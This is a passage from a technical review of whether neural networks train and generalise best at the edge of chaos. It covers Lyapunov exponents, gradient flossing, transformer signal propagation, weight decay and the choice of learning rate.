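One task was to repeat a stream of random numbers after a delay. Ordinary networks failed to learn it reliably with delays beyond 20 steps, while networks flossed before training learned it with delays of up to 40. A harder task was to compare two earlier binary inputs, one twice as far back as the other. At a delay of 70 steps, networks with no flossing, or with flossing only before training, did no better than guessing. A second episode of flossing after 500 epochs of training raised accuracy above 80%.

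One reason the ordinary networks did so badly is that they started with g = 1, which is critical only without input. If the inputs and their weights are both standard normal, as in Engelken's demonstration of the method, a rough calculation puts the largest exponent near −0.4 per step. Another reason is that the task requires more than one exponent near zero. To repeat a stream after 40 steps, a network must hold 40 numbers at once, but even without input only seven or eight of its 80 exponents would lie above −0.05.

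Engelken's results fit this explanation. Longer delays required flossing more exponents, though Engelken points out that in these tasks a longer delay also means the network must remember more numbers. Controlling the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, or the Jacobian of each step separately, did not give the same improvement. The improvement depends on how the Jacobians combine over many steps, including whether each step preserves the directions that the previous step preserved.

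This is better evidence that the exponents play a causal role than a comparison across values of g, because the method acts on the exponents directly. But it also changes the weights, which could help in other ways, and the tasks are synthetic, with long memory as the main difficulty. Continuing gradient flossing throughout training sometimes made performance worse, and Engelken suggests a trade-off between carrying gradients over long times and doing the nonlinear computation a task requires. Exponents near zero help a network start learning, but are not necessarily best at the end of training.

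### Two edges in a transformer

A transformer processes many tokens at once, each a piece of text or a patch of an image. Its attention layers mix information between tokens, and small feedforward networks between these layers act on each token separately. In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) treat the tokens as interacting particles that move from layer to layer.

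In a transformer with random weights, attention pulls the tokens towards their average, while the feedforward networks can push them apart if their weights are large enough. If attention has the stronger effect, all the tokens end up pointing in the same direction, and the model loses the differences between them. If the feedforward networks have the stronger effect, nearby tokens separate until every pair is at the same angle. Cowsik and colleagues define an angle exponent, λₐ, which is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

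They also define a gradient exponent, λ_g, which is positive if gradients explode across the layers and negative if they vanish. In a plain feedforward network both exponents change sign at χ₁ = 1. In a transformer they change sign in different places, because the first concerns differences between tokens while the second also includes changes that all the tokens share. Attention averages away the differences but lets a shared change through. For a range of weight sizes, tokens therefore collapse together while gradients explode. (Both exponents measure the growth of squared quantities, so they are twice as large as exponents defined by distance, but their signs are the same.)

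To test whether these exponents matter for training, Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers to recognise 101 kinds of food in photographs. They varied the size of the random initial weights and the strength of the attention and feedforward branches, and trained every model for 15 epochs at the same learning rate. The final test loss reached its lowest values only when both exponents had started near zero. A formula that weights the two exponents, then uses whichever is further from zero, fitted the test losses closely up to the level of random guessing.

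Two numbers computed before training predict an impressive amount about the result. But the experiment does not show whether models near the double edge generalised better or only trained better, because a model that fails to learn also has a high test loss. The formula's weights were fitted to the same runs, and some initialisations might have done better at another learning rate. Both exponents also approach zero whenever the branches are weak, so part of the pattern could come from the benefit of weak branches in deep models.

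Language models usually let each token attend only to earlier ones. The calculations for wide networks no longer apply exactly with this restriction, so Cowsik and colleagues measured the two exponents numerically. Both tended to rise, which moved the two edges towards smaller weights and weaker branches, but the overall results were similar.

### Residual connections and normalisation

A residual connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. It makes the edge of chaos much easier to stay near. Suppose each block turns x into √(1 − α²)x + αf(x), where f is a random branch that multiplies squared differences by χ. The whole block then multiplies them by about

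1 + α²(χ − 1)

With χ = 2, a stack of 50 blocks without residual connections would multiply small squared differences by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Residual connections with α² = 1/50 reduce that factor to 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7. With χ = 0.5, the factor would be about 10⁻¹⁵ without residual connections and about 0.6 with them. Scaling α² as 1/depth keeps the total factor moderate at any depth, so Cowsik and colleagues think their theory explains the success of this common choice.

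Engelken and colleagues compare the leak in the 1988 recurrent network to a skip connection, since it preserves part of a unit's state even when the unit no longer responds to its inputs. Without the leak, strong coupling makes many exponents very negative, and the corresponding gradients vanish.

Normalisation rescales a signal to a standard length. This prevents signals from growing out of control in a ReLU network with large weights, but it does not automatically put the network at the edge of chaos. For example, if each layer of a wide ReLU network subtracts the mean of its outputs and then rescales them, χ₁ is π/(π − 1), about 1.47, whatever the size of the weights. A small squared difference between two signals would then grow about 200 million-fold over 50 layers.

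Normalisation works better with residual connections. Many transformers normalise the input to each branch but not the residual path. The signal on that path grows with every block, so each new branch changes it proportionally less. If the branches have equal strength, a rough calculation shows that squared relative differences scale with depth L as L^(χ − 1) rather than exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent per layer then tends to zero in a very deep network whether χ is above or below 1, so it no longer marks a sharp boundary.

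Farid notes that several methods of stabilising transformers make the step from one layer to the next smaller, either by scaling down the branches or by moving the normalisation inside them. *Transformers Get Stable* describes a scaling scheme that keeps the size of signals and gradients constant throughout the model, and reports training transformers with 1,000 layers.

All these settings describe an untrained network, and training can move the network away from them. In Pythia, a family of open language models, Farid found that training made each layer stretch small differences more, but that the stretched directions of consecutive layers became less aligned. The increase within single layers therefore overstates how much more sensitive the whole network became.

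## Do networks generalise best when their own signals are at the edge of chaos?

Small networks often have their lowest test loss close to the point where their own signals turn chaotic, but this is also roughly where they start to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on unseen data. Most of the evidence comes from one group of physicists in Singapore. In theory, very wide networks should also stay near the edge, but for a different reason, because deep networks far on the ordered side are hard to train, while those far on the chaotic side can memorise their training data without learning anything that applies to new examples.

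### Iterating a network that normally runs once

A feedforward image classifier processes each image once, so it has no long-run behaviour to measure. In *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Feng, Zhang and Lai (2019) create this behaviour by feeding the values of a late hidden layer back into the trained network as if they were another image, and repeating this hundreds of times. To make this possible, they give that layer as many units as the image has values, which is 784 for a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, and leave out the final classification layer after training.

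If two almost identical images end up in the same state or cycle, the network is in the ordered phase. If they stay apart, it is chaotic. The transition lies at about

‖J*‖/√N = 1

where N is the number of values, J* is the Jacobian of one full pass at the average state that the iteration settles into, and ‖J*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A small change in a random direction grows by a factor of about ‖J*‖/√N per pass, so the logarithm of this number approximates the largest Lyapunov exponent. The approximation treats the Jacobians of successive passes as independent random matrices, which those of a trained network are not, but it agreed reasonably well with directly tracked pairs of images.

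Feng and colleagues argue that a network at this transition processes the most information. Before chaos begins, the iteration settles into a cycle, and a cycle of L states can distinguish up to L outcomes. The cycles are longest just before chaos, and once chaos begins, the states blur together. They confirmed this for the logistic map, a standard one-variable example of chaos, but found the information too hard to estimate in real networks. The argument also mostly concerns the information that remains after many passes through the network. A classifier makes only one pass, and it should discard most of the information in an image.

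Their experiments support the prediction more directly. They trained a network with hidden layers of 100 and 784 ReLU units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Its test loss was lowest at epoch 7, when ‖J*‖/√N was about 1. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 also did best near the transition, at epoch 5. Both networks then became chaotic, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened.

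Two deeper designs, a residual network and a densely connected one, approached the edge of chaos from the chaotic side as their accuracy improved. A 40-layer version of the dense network stayed chaotic throughout. Adding dropout and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, brought it to the edge and reduced the generalisation gap.

However, two networks that make identical predictions can be in different phases. Rescaling the weights on either side of the last hidden ReLU layer can make that layer's outputs 1,000 times smaller without changing any prediction, and the iterated map then stretches differences 1,000 times less. A large enough reduction puts any of these networks in the ordered phase. The edge can therefore mark the best network only because of the scale that ordinary training happens to give the weights.

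Iteration is more natural for ALBERT, a language model that normally applies one transformer layer repeatedly. *Transient Chaos in BERT* (2021) reports that ALBERT shows transient chaos when the layer is applied more times than usual, and that the chaos lasts longer in the trained model than in one with random weights. This comparison doesn't show whether more chaos would make a trained model better.

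### From order to chaos on Fashion-MNIST

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, simplified the set-up until they could calculate the transition. Their network has one hidden layer of 784 tanh units, so one pass of the iterated map is

x → tanh(Wx)

If the entries of W behave like random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation g/√N, this is a leak-free version of the random recurrent network, and chaos begins at g = 1. Zhang and colleagues could therefore estimate the phase from the weights alone.

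Training started at g = 0.5 and ran for 500 epochs on the 60,000 images, using SGD with momentum. The weights grew steadily, and the network drifted from order into chaos. The test loss was lowest near g = 1, where test accuracy was also close to its maximum.

In the ordered phase, g² grew in a straight line, by an amount per epoch of

Dη / ((1 − α)B)

where η is the learning rate, α the momentum, B the batch size and D a constant that depends on the network and the data. Their figures imply that D is about 12. With a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 32 and no momentum, g² should therefore take about 200 epochs to rise from 0.25 to 1. A momentum of 0.9 would cut this to about 20. Within the range they tested, these settings changed how soon the network reached the edge but hardly changed its test loss there. Beyond the edge, the weights grew more slowly and the simple formula failed.

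Weight decay can stop this drift. Setting the growth equal to the shrinkage gives the decay strength that should hold the network at a chosen g:

strength ≈ D / (4Sg²)

where S is the number of training examples. The learning rate, momentum and batch size cancel because they affect growth and shrinkage equally. For g = 1 the formula gives 0.00005. The network actually needed 0.00009 to stay at the edge, and that strength also gave the highest test accuracy, averaged over ten runs. With weaker decay, the network became chaotic and overfitted. With stronger decay, it remained ordered and underfitted.

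### Edge of chaos or onset of overfitting?

When the average weight is close to zero, g² is the sum of the squared weights divided by N. Zhang and colleagues' results can therefore be restated, without mentioning chaos, as showing that the network generalises best when its weights are neither too small nor too large. People who use weight decay or stop training early already expect this, even for models with no hidden layers.

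The theory adds a specific value, g = 1, but that value depends on the units in which the images are stored. Doubling every pixel value and halving W leaves all the hidden values and predictions unchanged but moves a network from g = 1 to g = 0.5.

A good way to separate the two explanations is to change how easily the network overfits without moving the edge. Feng (2024), in *Asymptotic Edge of Chaos as Guiding Principle for Neural Network Training*, did this by shuffling 20% of the training labels. A network held at the edge still had the best test accuracy, and it largely avoided fitting the wrong labels. Noisier labels usually require stronger regularisation, so if the best value of g really did not move, the result supports the edge-of-chaos explanation.

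When Feng shuffled all the labels, leaving nothing to learn, networks in the ordered phase did not fit them, but networks in the chaotic phase fitted more of them the further into chaos they went. Both explanations predict this, because larger weights make memorising easier. The results for deeper networks are less clear. These networks became more accurate as they became less chaotic. That doesn't look like the onset of overfitting, but almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy.

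### Repeated transitions in an overtrained LSTM

The same group found a more complex pattern in an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with gates that control what its state keeps. In *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM with 60 hidden units to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 70% of 50,000 reviews for training and the rest for testing. They froze the layers before and after the LSTM, so training changed only about 22,300 weights. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with Adam, far longer than it needed.

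After every epoch, they gave the network 500 test reviews, each cut or padded to 500 tokens. They then slightly perturbed its hidden state and ran it on blank input for another 1,100 steps to see whether the perturbation died out. This is less artificial than iterating an image classifier, because an LSTM applies the same map at every step. But the network has already read the review by then, so the extra steps don't affect its answer.

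The network first became chaotic at epoch 114, which was also the epoch with the lowest test loss. Its accuracy there was 88.34%. Between epochs 500 and 1,000, the test loss went through eight cycles, each with a long rise followed by a fall within a single epoch. As the loss rose, the network usually became more chaotic, and when the loss fell, it usually returned to order.

Wei and colleagues suggest, as a plausible but unproven explanation, that the first transition to chaos gives the best network because it is the slowest. In simple maps such as x → rx(1 − tanh x), the period doublings before the first onset of chaos cover a wide range of r, while later ordered windows are narrow. If growing weights act like an increasing r, training has more time to find good weights near the first transition.

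Two more runs with the same settings had their best epochs at 190 and 120, again at the first transition. But at the later drops in loss, the perturbation did not die out completely. Wei and colleagues think there was either a brief return to order, which one measurement per epoch was too coarse to catch, or a switch between chaotic attractors. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) also notes that a drop in loss can accompany such a switch. If both kinds of change count as support, it is hard to say what drop would contradict the theory.

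They then trained two sets of ten networks on Yelp reviews. Those with 100 hidden units and a learning rate of 0.0005 each had 12 to 18 sudden descents. Those with 60 units and a learning rate of 0.0003 mostly stayed in the ordered phase and had none. In separate single runs with these settings, the larger network reached 80.7% accuracy, and two of the smaller ones reached 79.3% and 80.0%. So staying mostly in the ordered phase may lower accuracy by about a percentage point, though some of that difference could come from the network's smaller size.

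The cycles also barely affected accuracy. In the overfitting phase, the loss on the misclassified reviews, roughly 75 out of 500, rose and fell with the chaos, probably because the network became more confident in its mistakes, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. Growing weights could cause both the overconfidence and the chaos, and a sudden jump in the weights could then reduce both. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may contribute. Their runs with plain SGD showed no repeated descents, although sudden, lasting changes in test loss still coincided with changes in the sign of the exponent.

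### Trainable networks that do not generalise

The phase a network starts in affects training and generalisation differently. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019) show this in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, using the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′). The kernel is the inner product of two gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, one at each input. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. In an infinitely wide network trained on squared error, the kernel stays fixed during training, so we can predict the whole course of training from the initial weights.

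Two quantities matter. The condition number of the kernel on the training examples, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, determines how long training takes. This is because the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, while the smallest sets the speed of the slowest part of learning. The prediction for new inputs after training is

Θ(new, train) Θ(train, train)⁻¹ Y

where Y contains the training labels, shifted to have mean zero. If this prediction shrinks to zero for every new input, the network has not learned anything general.

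Suppose two training images are labelled +1 and −1, and the kernel of each image with itself is 1. In a deep ordered network, all signals become alike, so the kernel between the two images might be 0.99. The condition number is then 1.99/0.01 = 199, so training is slow. But a new image whose kernel values with the two are 0.996 and 0.990 gets a prediction of 0.006/0.01 = 0.6, which is correctly closer to the label of the more similar image.

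In a deep chaotic network, even similar images produce unrelated signals. The kernel between the two training images might be 0.01, which gives a condition number of 1.02 and makes training easy. But a new image whose kernel values with them are 0.02 and 0.01 gets a prediction of only about 0.01. The network has memorised the two training answers, but they barely affect its predictions for other images.

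The table gives the behaviour at large depth l, with m training examples. As before, χ₁ is the growth factor for small squared differences between signals. The factor χ_c, which is below 1 in the chaotic phase, determines how quickly the similarity between signals from different inputs settles to its final value.

| Phase at initialisation | Condition number | Predictions for new inputs |
|---|---|---|
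| Ordered | grows roughly as 1/(lχ₁ˡ) | still depend on the data at any depth |
| Edge of chaos | approaches (m + 2)/2 | shrink as 1/l |
| Chaotic | approaches 1 | shrink as l(χ_c/χ₁)ˡ |

Xiao and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted its training images perfectly but got about 10% of the test images right, the same as guessing. In the ordered phase, deep networks failed to fit the training data.

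This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that exploding gradients make deep chaotic networks untrainable. The difference is that Xiao and colleagues set each network's learning rate to a tenth of its theoretical limit, which falls exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase.

For deep networks, the edge is therefore a compromise between slow training on the ordered side and predictions that fade with depth on the chaotic side. With unlimited training time, the theory would favour ordered networks for generalisation, because their predictions don't fade with depth, while those at the edge still fade slowly. In shallow networks neither problem is severe, so a wide range of initial weights should work.

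The theory is least reliable for deep chaotic networks, which it predicts will generalise worst. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that, at realistic widths, the kernel changes little during training in the ordered phase but substantially in deep chaotic networks. The fixed-kernel calculation applies in the chaotic phase only when the network is shallow relative to its width. The failure on CIFAR-10 is still real, but the theory may mispredict how quickly it sets in as depth increases.

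### Exponents of trained networks

An average exponent can hide large differences between inputs. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) calculated the largest exponent separately for each input, over a single pass through the trained layers. In their simplest task, a network classified points on a plane as inside or outside a circle. The exponent was large and positive in a narrow ridge along the boundary between the classes, where a small shift in the input should change the answer.

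The ridges were sharpest in deep, narrow networks and disappeared as the layers became wider. In very wide networks, random hidden layers already separate the classes fairly well, so training does not need to create strong local stretching.

They also trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each on MNIST. Images with larger exponents, to which the network was more sensitive, were more often misclassified, and networks trained from different starts disagreed about them more. A good classifier needs to be sensitive near the boundaries between classes and insensitive elsewhere, so no single value of the exponent can describe it.

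In the task with points on a plane, training moved the distribution of exponents towards zero whether the initial weights were ordered, critical or chaotic. Storm and colleagues attribute this to the ridges, because the network needs both positive and negative exponents. An average exponent near zero could then result from learning to classify, without itself having any special benefit.

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) found matching ridges in networks that replace layers with a continuous flow. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) shows that ridges do not always appear. In an ideal classifier for two equally common, bell-shaped classes, the exponent always peaks at the boundary when measured at the output probability. When measured one step earlier, at the raw score that becomes the probability, it peaks if the network was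 trained with squared error but not with cross-entropy, even though both networks draw the same boundary. With three or more classes, the exponent can even have a local minimum at the boundary.

Farid compared the stretching within single layers of Pythia models with that of the whole stack at several points during training, averaging over eight prompts. In the model with 70 million weights, the mean exponent of single layers rose from 0.75 to 2.32, while the exponent of all six layers together, divided by six, rose only from 0.87 to about 1.1. In the 12-layer model with 160 million weights, the single-layer mean rose from 0.59 to 2.17, while the exponent of the whole stack, divided by 12, rose from 0.45 to 0.58.

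These pairs of numbers are not quite comparable, because Farid subtracts the growth in the signal's overall length from the layer exponents but not from those of the stack. Without the subtraction, the layer average in the smaller model is just over 3 instead of about 1.3. If the direction each layer stretched most were also the one the next layer stretched most, the whole model would amplify a small difference about 100 million times, but it actually amplifies it roughly 700 times.

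The stack's exponent settled within the first 3% of training, while the layers' exponents were still rising at the end. Neither moved towards zero. This does not show that Pythia is chaotic, because these exponents measure stretching only in the most stretched direction, over a few layers. A random square layer at the edge of chaos stretches one direction by a factor of about 2, which gives an exponent of about 0.69, but leaves the length of a typical small difference unchanged. Farid did not test whether models with different exponents generalise differently.

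### Does moving a network to the edge improve it?

*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) is the widest comparison of trained networks. It covers 80 ImageNet classifiers, including large residual networks and vision transformers. All had positive exponents, and those with exponents closer to zero tended to be more accurate, so the pattern is not confined to small networks. Measures of the dynamics alone explained 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for measures of size. But newer models also benefit from better training methods, which could improve accuracy and reduce the exponent without one causing the other. The same problem affects the paper's finding that, within the same architecture, an updated training recipe usually improved accuracy and reduced stretching.

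Vock and Meisel also intervened directly, though only on MNIST. They added a penalty to the training loss,

a(λ_target − λ)²

where λ is the network's current exponent and a sets the strength of the penalty. With four different ways of choosing the initial weights, networks with the penalty had higher test accuracy than those without it. That comparison alone could just show that regularisation helps. More convincingly, they also tried targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 with seven penalty strengths, and accuracy was highest for networks that ended up near zero. This is the best evidence here for a causal effect, but changing the exponent also changes the weights in other ways, and MNIST is too easy to show whether the benefit would carry over to harder tasks.

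One can also intervene before training by choosing the initial weights. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculates that the edge for a typical narrow network lies at larger weights than infinite-width theory predicts. For tanh networks with 64 units per layer and a bias variance of 0.05, the critical weight variance rises by about 0.14. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks initialised at this corrected edge trained in fewer steps and reached higher accuracy than those given standard initialisation at its usual settings. The advantage was small in shallow networks and large in deep ones, where most of the standard methods failed, so much of the benefit probably comes from making deep networks trainable.

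## Which learning rates give the best test accuracy, and are they at an edge?

In image classifiers trained at a constant learning rate, test accuracy tends to be highest at about the largest rate at which training still converges. If the rate falls later in training, the best starting rate is somewhat higher. The best rates therefore lie near the edge of convergence, which may not be the edge of chaos, because training can stop converging well before it becomes chaotic. The experiments that located the edge of convergence did not measure Lyapunov exponents.

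### Four measures of success

The "best" learning rate can mean the best by any of four measures:

- **Training speed** is the number of epochs a network needs to reach a fixed accuracy. For the MNIST network of Jiménez-González and colleagues, the best rate by this measure was about 7.5.
- **Final test accuracy at a constant rate** is measured after a set number of epochs, with no change in the learning rate.
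- **Test accuracy after lowering the rate** is closer to practice, since most practical training ends at a much lower rate than its highest one.
- **The generalisation gap** can be small even when training fails. A rate so high that the network learns nothing gives a gap of about zero.

Lowering the learning rate matters because a high constant rate keeps the weights moving. In the earlier example, where SGD fits a single weight to the data points 1 and −1, one at a time, the weight's typical distance from its best value is 0.58 at a learning rate of 0.5 but only 0.07 at 0.01. A network can likewise be in a very good region of weight space and still score badly until the rate falls.

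The best learning rate can differ even between two measures of performance on unseen data. In *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025), a small language model predicted held-out text best at a learning rate of 0.0007, but its average score on a set of tasks was highest at 0.00055. That peak may be partly luck, because the score was 37.5 there but only 35.8 at 0.0005 and 35.1 at 0.0006.

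### Convergence, irregular equilibrium and divergence

Many networks contain normalisation layers, and for the weights w before such a layer, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal learning rate. Doubling these weights leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the gradient. The step is then half as long and the weights are twice as long, so their direction changes a quarter as much. The effective learning rate therefore drifts during training as ‖w‖ changes, even when η is constant.

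Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, removed this drift by rescaling the weights to the same total length after every step. They trained a three-layer convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with minibatches of 128 images, for 1,000 epochs. The effective rates ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 5, and training behaved in three ways:

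1. At low rates, it converged to a very low training loss.
2. At intermediate rates, the loss fell to some level and then fluctuated around it. They call this a chaotic equilibrium.
3. At high rates, the network did no better than guessing.

Among the rates that converged, higher ones gave flatter minima and lower test error. Faster training doesn't fully explain this, because when Kodryan and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss, those with higher rates still had lower test error. The exception was the very lowest rates, where the runs followed the same path.

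They also trained an ordinary residual network on CIFAR-10, with momentum and no constraint on its weights. Training did not converge at constant rates of 0.01 and above, and the most accurate network came from the largest rate tested below 0.01. When the rate instead followed a cosine curve down to zero over 200 epochs, the best starting rates were between 0.02 and 0.5. A cosine schedule that starts at 0.2 stays above 0.01 for about the first 171 epochs, so the best networks spent most of their training at rates too high for convergence.

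### How high should the starting rate be?

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, looked for the best starting learning rate more precisely. They trained a residual network with fixed-length weights on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at a constant rate. They then either trained it for another 200 epochs at a rate low enough for training to converge, or averaged its weights over several more epochs at the original rate.

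The final accuracy depended on where the first rate lay relative to the convergence threshold:

- **Below the threshold**, lowering the rate or averaging the weights made almost no difference.
- **Just above it**, the final networks were better than any trained at a constant rate that converged, and they were about equally good whichever lower rate came second.
- **Well above it**, the final networks were worse, and their accuracy depended on the second rate. Adding a 200-epoch stage just above the threshold before the final drop restored almost all the lost accuracy.
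- **In the divergent range**, the first stage learned nothing useful, although it was sometimes a better starting point for low rates than fresh random weights.

The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and with other types of network, though the gains were smaller for a simple convolutional network.

The need for an intermediate stage helps explain why cosine schedules work with a wide range of starting rates. A gradual schedule passes through the useful rates wherever it starts, provided it spends long enough at those rates.

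The convergence threshold also depends on how long training lasts. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 epochs instead of 200, some runs just above the threshold converged, to minima about as good as those reached by lowering the rate. They estimate that convergence would take unrealistically long at a rate of about 0.001, which gave the best results when the rate was later lowered. So in part of this range the "equilibrium" is only a very slow approach to a minimum.

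They repeated the experiment with an ordinary residual network, using momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images. The best networks reached about 95% test accuracy, no worse than with a standard schedule. But they placed the threshold roughly at the constant rate with the highest accuracy, because the altered images prevented full convergence at low rates. So here "just above the threshold" means only that the best starting rate is a little higher than the best constant rate.

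### Is the convergence threshold an edge of chaos?

A run can fail to converge without being chaotic. In the double well, for example, convergence to a minimum ends at η = 1 but chaos begins only near 1.302.

The same is true of the simplest example that Kodryan and colleagues use to explain their equilibrium. Its loss is

αx²/(x² + y²)

which depends only on the direction of the weight vector (x, y). With the vector's length fixed at 1, gradient descent converges if η is below 1/α. Above that, the loss settles at ½(α − 1/η). A short calculation shows that the weights are then alternating between two mirror-image directions with equal loss, and that the exponent is

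ln|1 − 2/(αη)²|

which is negative at every learning rate above the threshold. With α = 1 and η = 2, for example, the loss stays at 0.25 while neighbouring runs move half as far apart at each step. This "chaotic equilibrium" is not chaotic at all.

Real networks could still be chaotic in this range. Their equilibrium looks irregular, but minibatch noise alone can cause that, so one would have to measure the exponent to find out.

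The edge of stability doesn't identify a best learning rate either, because networks reach it over a wide range of rates. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, batches of 4,096 images and learning rates spanning about seven orders of magnitude. At low rates, the sharpness ended below its starting value and the loss barely fell. At intermediate rates, the sharpness rose and the loss fell much further. At high rates, the sharpness settled at a value inversely proportional to the learning rate, as it does at the edge of stability, until training broke down.

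Lee and Lee conclude that learning is most effective at the edge of stability, but they judge this by training loss after 200,000 steps, which favours high rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, plain SGD covers only 0.02 units of training time in that many steps. Their results also show that, until training nears the edge, the usual form of momentum, set to 0.9, has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. This makes learning rates from different experiments hard to compare.

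### Language models

The usual advice is to choose the largest stable learning rate. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this as reasonable, especially if the rate rises gradually at the start and falls later. But for language models, the best rate can be well below the rate at which training diverges.

*Depth Memory* (2026) reports sweeps of the peak learning rate for ordinary transformers, used as a baseline for a new design. The table shows their loss on held-out text (lower is better).

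| Peak learning rate | 400 million weights | 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.5627 | 2.2554 |
| 0.001 | 2.5441 | 2.2496 |
| 0.002 | 2.5465 | 2.2633 |

Both models did best at a learning rate of 0.001. Doubling that rate raised the loss by only 0.1% in the smaller model and 0.6% in the larger, which is far from a training failure.

Loss also changes smoothly around the best rate. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) fits a parabola to held-out loss against the logarithm of the learning rate. When the best rate is estimated from five measurements instead of eight, the estimate is off by at most 4.1%, and the corresponding error in the loss is 0.04%. A parabola would probably fit less well if the best rate were at a sharp transition in performance.

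*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) finds that the best learning rate follows a power law in both the number of weights and the amount of training data. The dependence on data is hard to explain by chaos early in training, because two runs with the same settings are identical for the first 1,000 steps whether they stop after 80 billion tokens or 200 billion, and so have the same early Lyapunov exponents.

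Changing the optimiser can change the learning rate at which training diverges. In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), a language model diverged at a learning rate of 1 without momentum but trained well with a momentum of 0.9 or 0.95. With Adam and momentum, a larger rate gave lower training and validation losses than a rate of 0.0001. Because both losses were lower, the larger rate may have helped the model learn faster rather than generalise better. Language models often see most of their training text only once, which leaves little generalisation gap to reduce, so these sweeps mostly measure how well training lowers the loss.

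The effective learning rate seems to matter here too. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in models with up to about a billion weights, runs with different learning-rate schedules have closely matching loss curves if their effective rates match.

### Why might large steps help?

One explanation is that large steps prevent training from settling in sharp minima. Kodryan and colleagues took networks that had converged at a low learning rate and continued training them at a higher one. The runs first followed the same path, then jumped away from it and converged to a flatter minimum with lower test error. Lowering the rate never had this effect.

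Learning rates just above the convergence threshold seem to find a region of good minima. Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a network at such a rate, then finished training two copies of it, one at the smallest of their low rates and one at the largest. The two resulting networks were close together, with no loss barrier between them. The researchers compare the region to a bowl, with training bouncing between its walls until the rate falls.

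Learning rates just above the threshold may also improve test accuracy by changing which features the network learns. Sadrtdinov and colleagues built a classification task with 16 equally useful features, each enough on its own to give the answer. Networks trained at low rates relied a little on all of them and learned none of them well. Networks trained just above the threshold relied much more on one or a few, and had the highest test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks trained in this range relied most on medium-sized details, which earlier research had linked to good generalisation.

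Specialising helps only if the chosen features also predict the class in new data. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) find in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that large learning rates make networks less dependent on misleading features, such as a background that usually appears with one class. They attribute this partly to the confident mistakes these networks make on exceptions to the pattern. They also argue that much of the benefit of large rates on standard image tasks comes from reducing reliance on hidden correlations of this kind.

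Of the explanations for why large learning rates help, the closest to chaos is that large steps let training search more widely. Experiments by Sadrtdinov and colleagues count against the simplest version of this, in which more exploration is always better. Runs with learning rates well above the convergence threshold reached the most varied minima, but those minima were worse than the ones found from just above it. Passing through this lower range afterwards made up most of the difference, but did not produce better networks than starting there. Some exploration may still be useful.

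### Do flatter minima generalise better?

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that lower sharpness does not always go with better generalisation. In a ReLU network, one can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp by rescaling the weights of neighbouring layers, without changing the function the network computes. This is a problem for the idea that large steps help by excluding sharp minima, which implies that networks with lower sharpness should generalise better.

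The two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² shows the same effect. Its sharpness, u² + v², is 2 at the minimum u = v = 1 and about 100 at the minimum u = 10, v = 0.1, although the network multiplies its input by 1 in both cases. The Lyapunov exponents also differ, because at a learning rate of 0.4 one step shrinks a small difference across the valley to a fifth of its size at the first minimum but enlarges it 39-fold at the second. We therefore can't judge how well a network generalises from either the sharpness or the exponent at a minimum alone.

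Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 would almost never settle at the second minimum, which weakens this counterexample. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, therefore looked for counterexamples among minima that ordinary training does reach. They trained a standard image network without normalisation on CIFAR-10 until it got 99% of its training images right. Since training accuracy was the same in every run, the run with the highest test accuracy also had the smallest gap between training and test accuracy.

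With batches of 100 images, raising the learning rate η lowered the sharpness and improved test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, raising η also lowered the sharpness, which stayed close to 2/η, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. At intermediate batch sizes, the gain in test accuracy shrank gradually as the batches grew.

They also changed the sharpness in other ways:

- **Learning rate and batch size together.** For small batches, multiplying both by the same factor lowered the sharpness but left test accuracy about the same.
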